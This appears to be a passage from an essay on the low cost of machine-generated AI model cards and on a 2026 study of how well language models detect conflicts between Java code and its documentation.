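Generated cards cost very little. Qwen scored 0.15 on the study's cost index, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5-Mini, which wrote worse cards. As generating cards becomes almost free, a well-organised risk section will be even weaker evidence that anyone looked for risks. A language model can usefully collect test results scattered across papers and repositories, but it can't report a refusal rate that nobody measured.

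### Language models as consistency checkers

Language models could instead check existing cards for claims that are no longer true. Research on software suggests they would be worst at this where it matters most. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) planted errors in the documentation, the code or both for 456 Java functions. They asked seven language models to find any conflicts, without telling them whether to trust the code or the documentation.

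The models were much better at noticing faulty documentation than faulty code. To correct for false alarms, the researchers subtracted each model's false alarm rate on the original functions, which ranged from 6% to 39%, from its detection rate. The corrected rates were 55 to 77 percentage points for documentation errors and 14 to 43 points for code errors. When only the code had changed, detection was 21 to 43 points lower than when both the code and the documentation had.

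A perfect checker would detect a conflict between a description and its code equally well whichever of the two had been altered. These models seem better at spotting a description that looks wrong than at working out that the code no longer matches a sensible description. Their confidence was little help, since six of the seven were about as confident when they missed a conflict as when they found one.

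If a developer updates a model but not its card, a claimed refusal rate of 98% will look just as plausible after the true rate falls to 94%. The checker's task is also harder here than in the experiment, where it could read the Java code. A model's weights are billions of numbers, which the checker can't read as a description of behaviour.

The numbers may not apply directly outside the study. The planted errors were artificial, and the code errors may simply have been harder to see. The study used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better. One finding also understates what the models noticed, because Opus often recognised a conflict but blamed only the documentation, which the study counted as a miss.

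Ulfat and colleagues recommend using language models for a first check of documentation, alongside human review or tests that run the code. For model cards, a language model could flag claims that are vague, contradict each other or don't specify a model version. It could also list the claims that an update might have affected, so the developer knows which tests to rerun.
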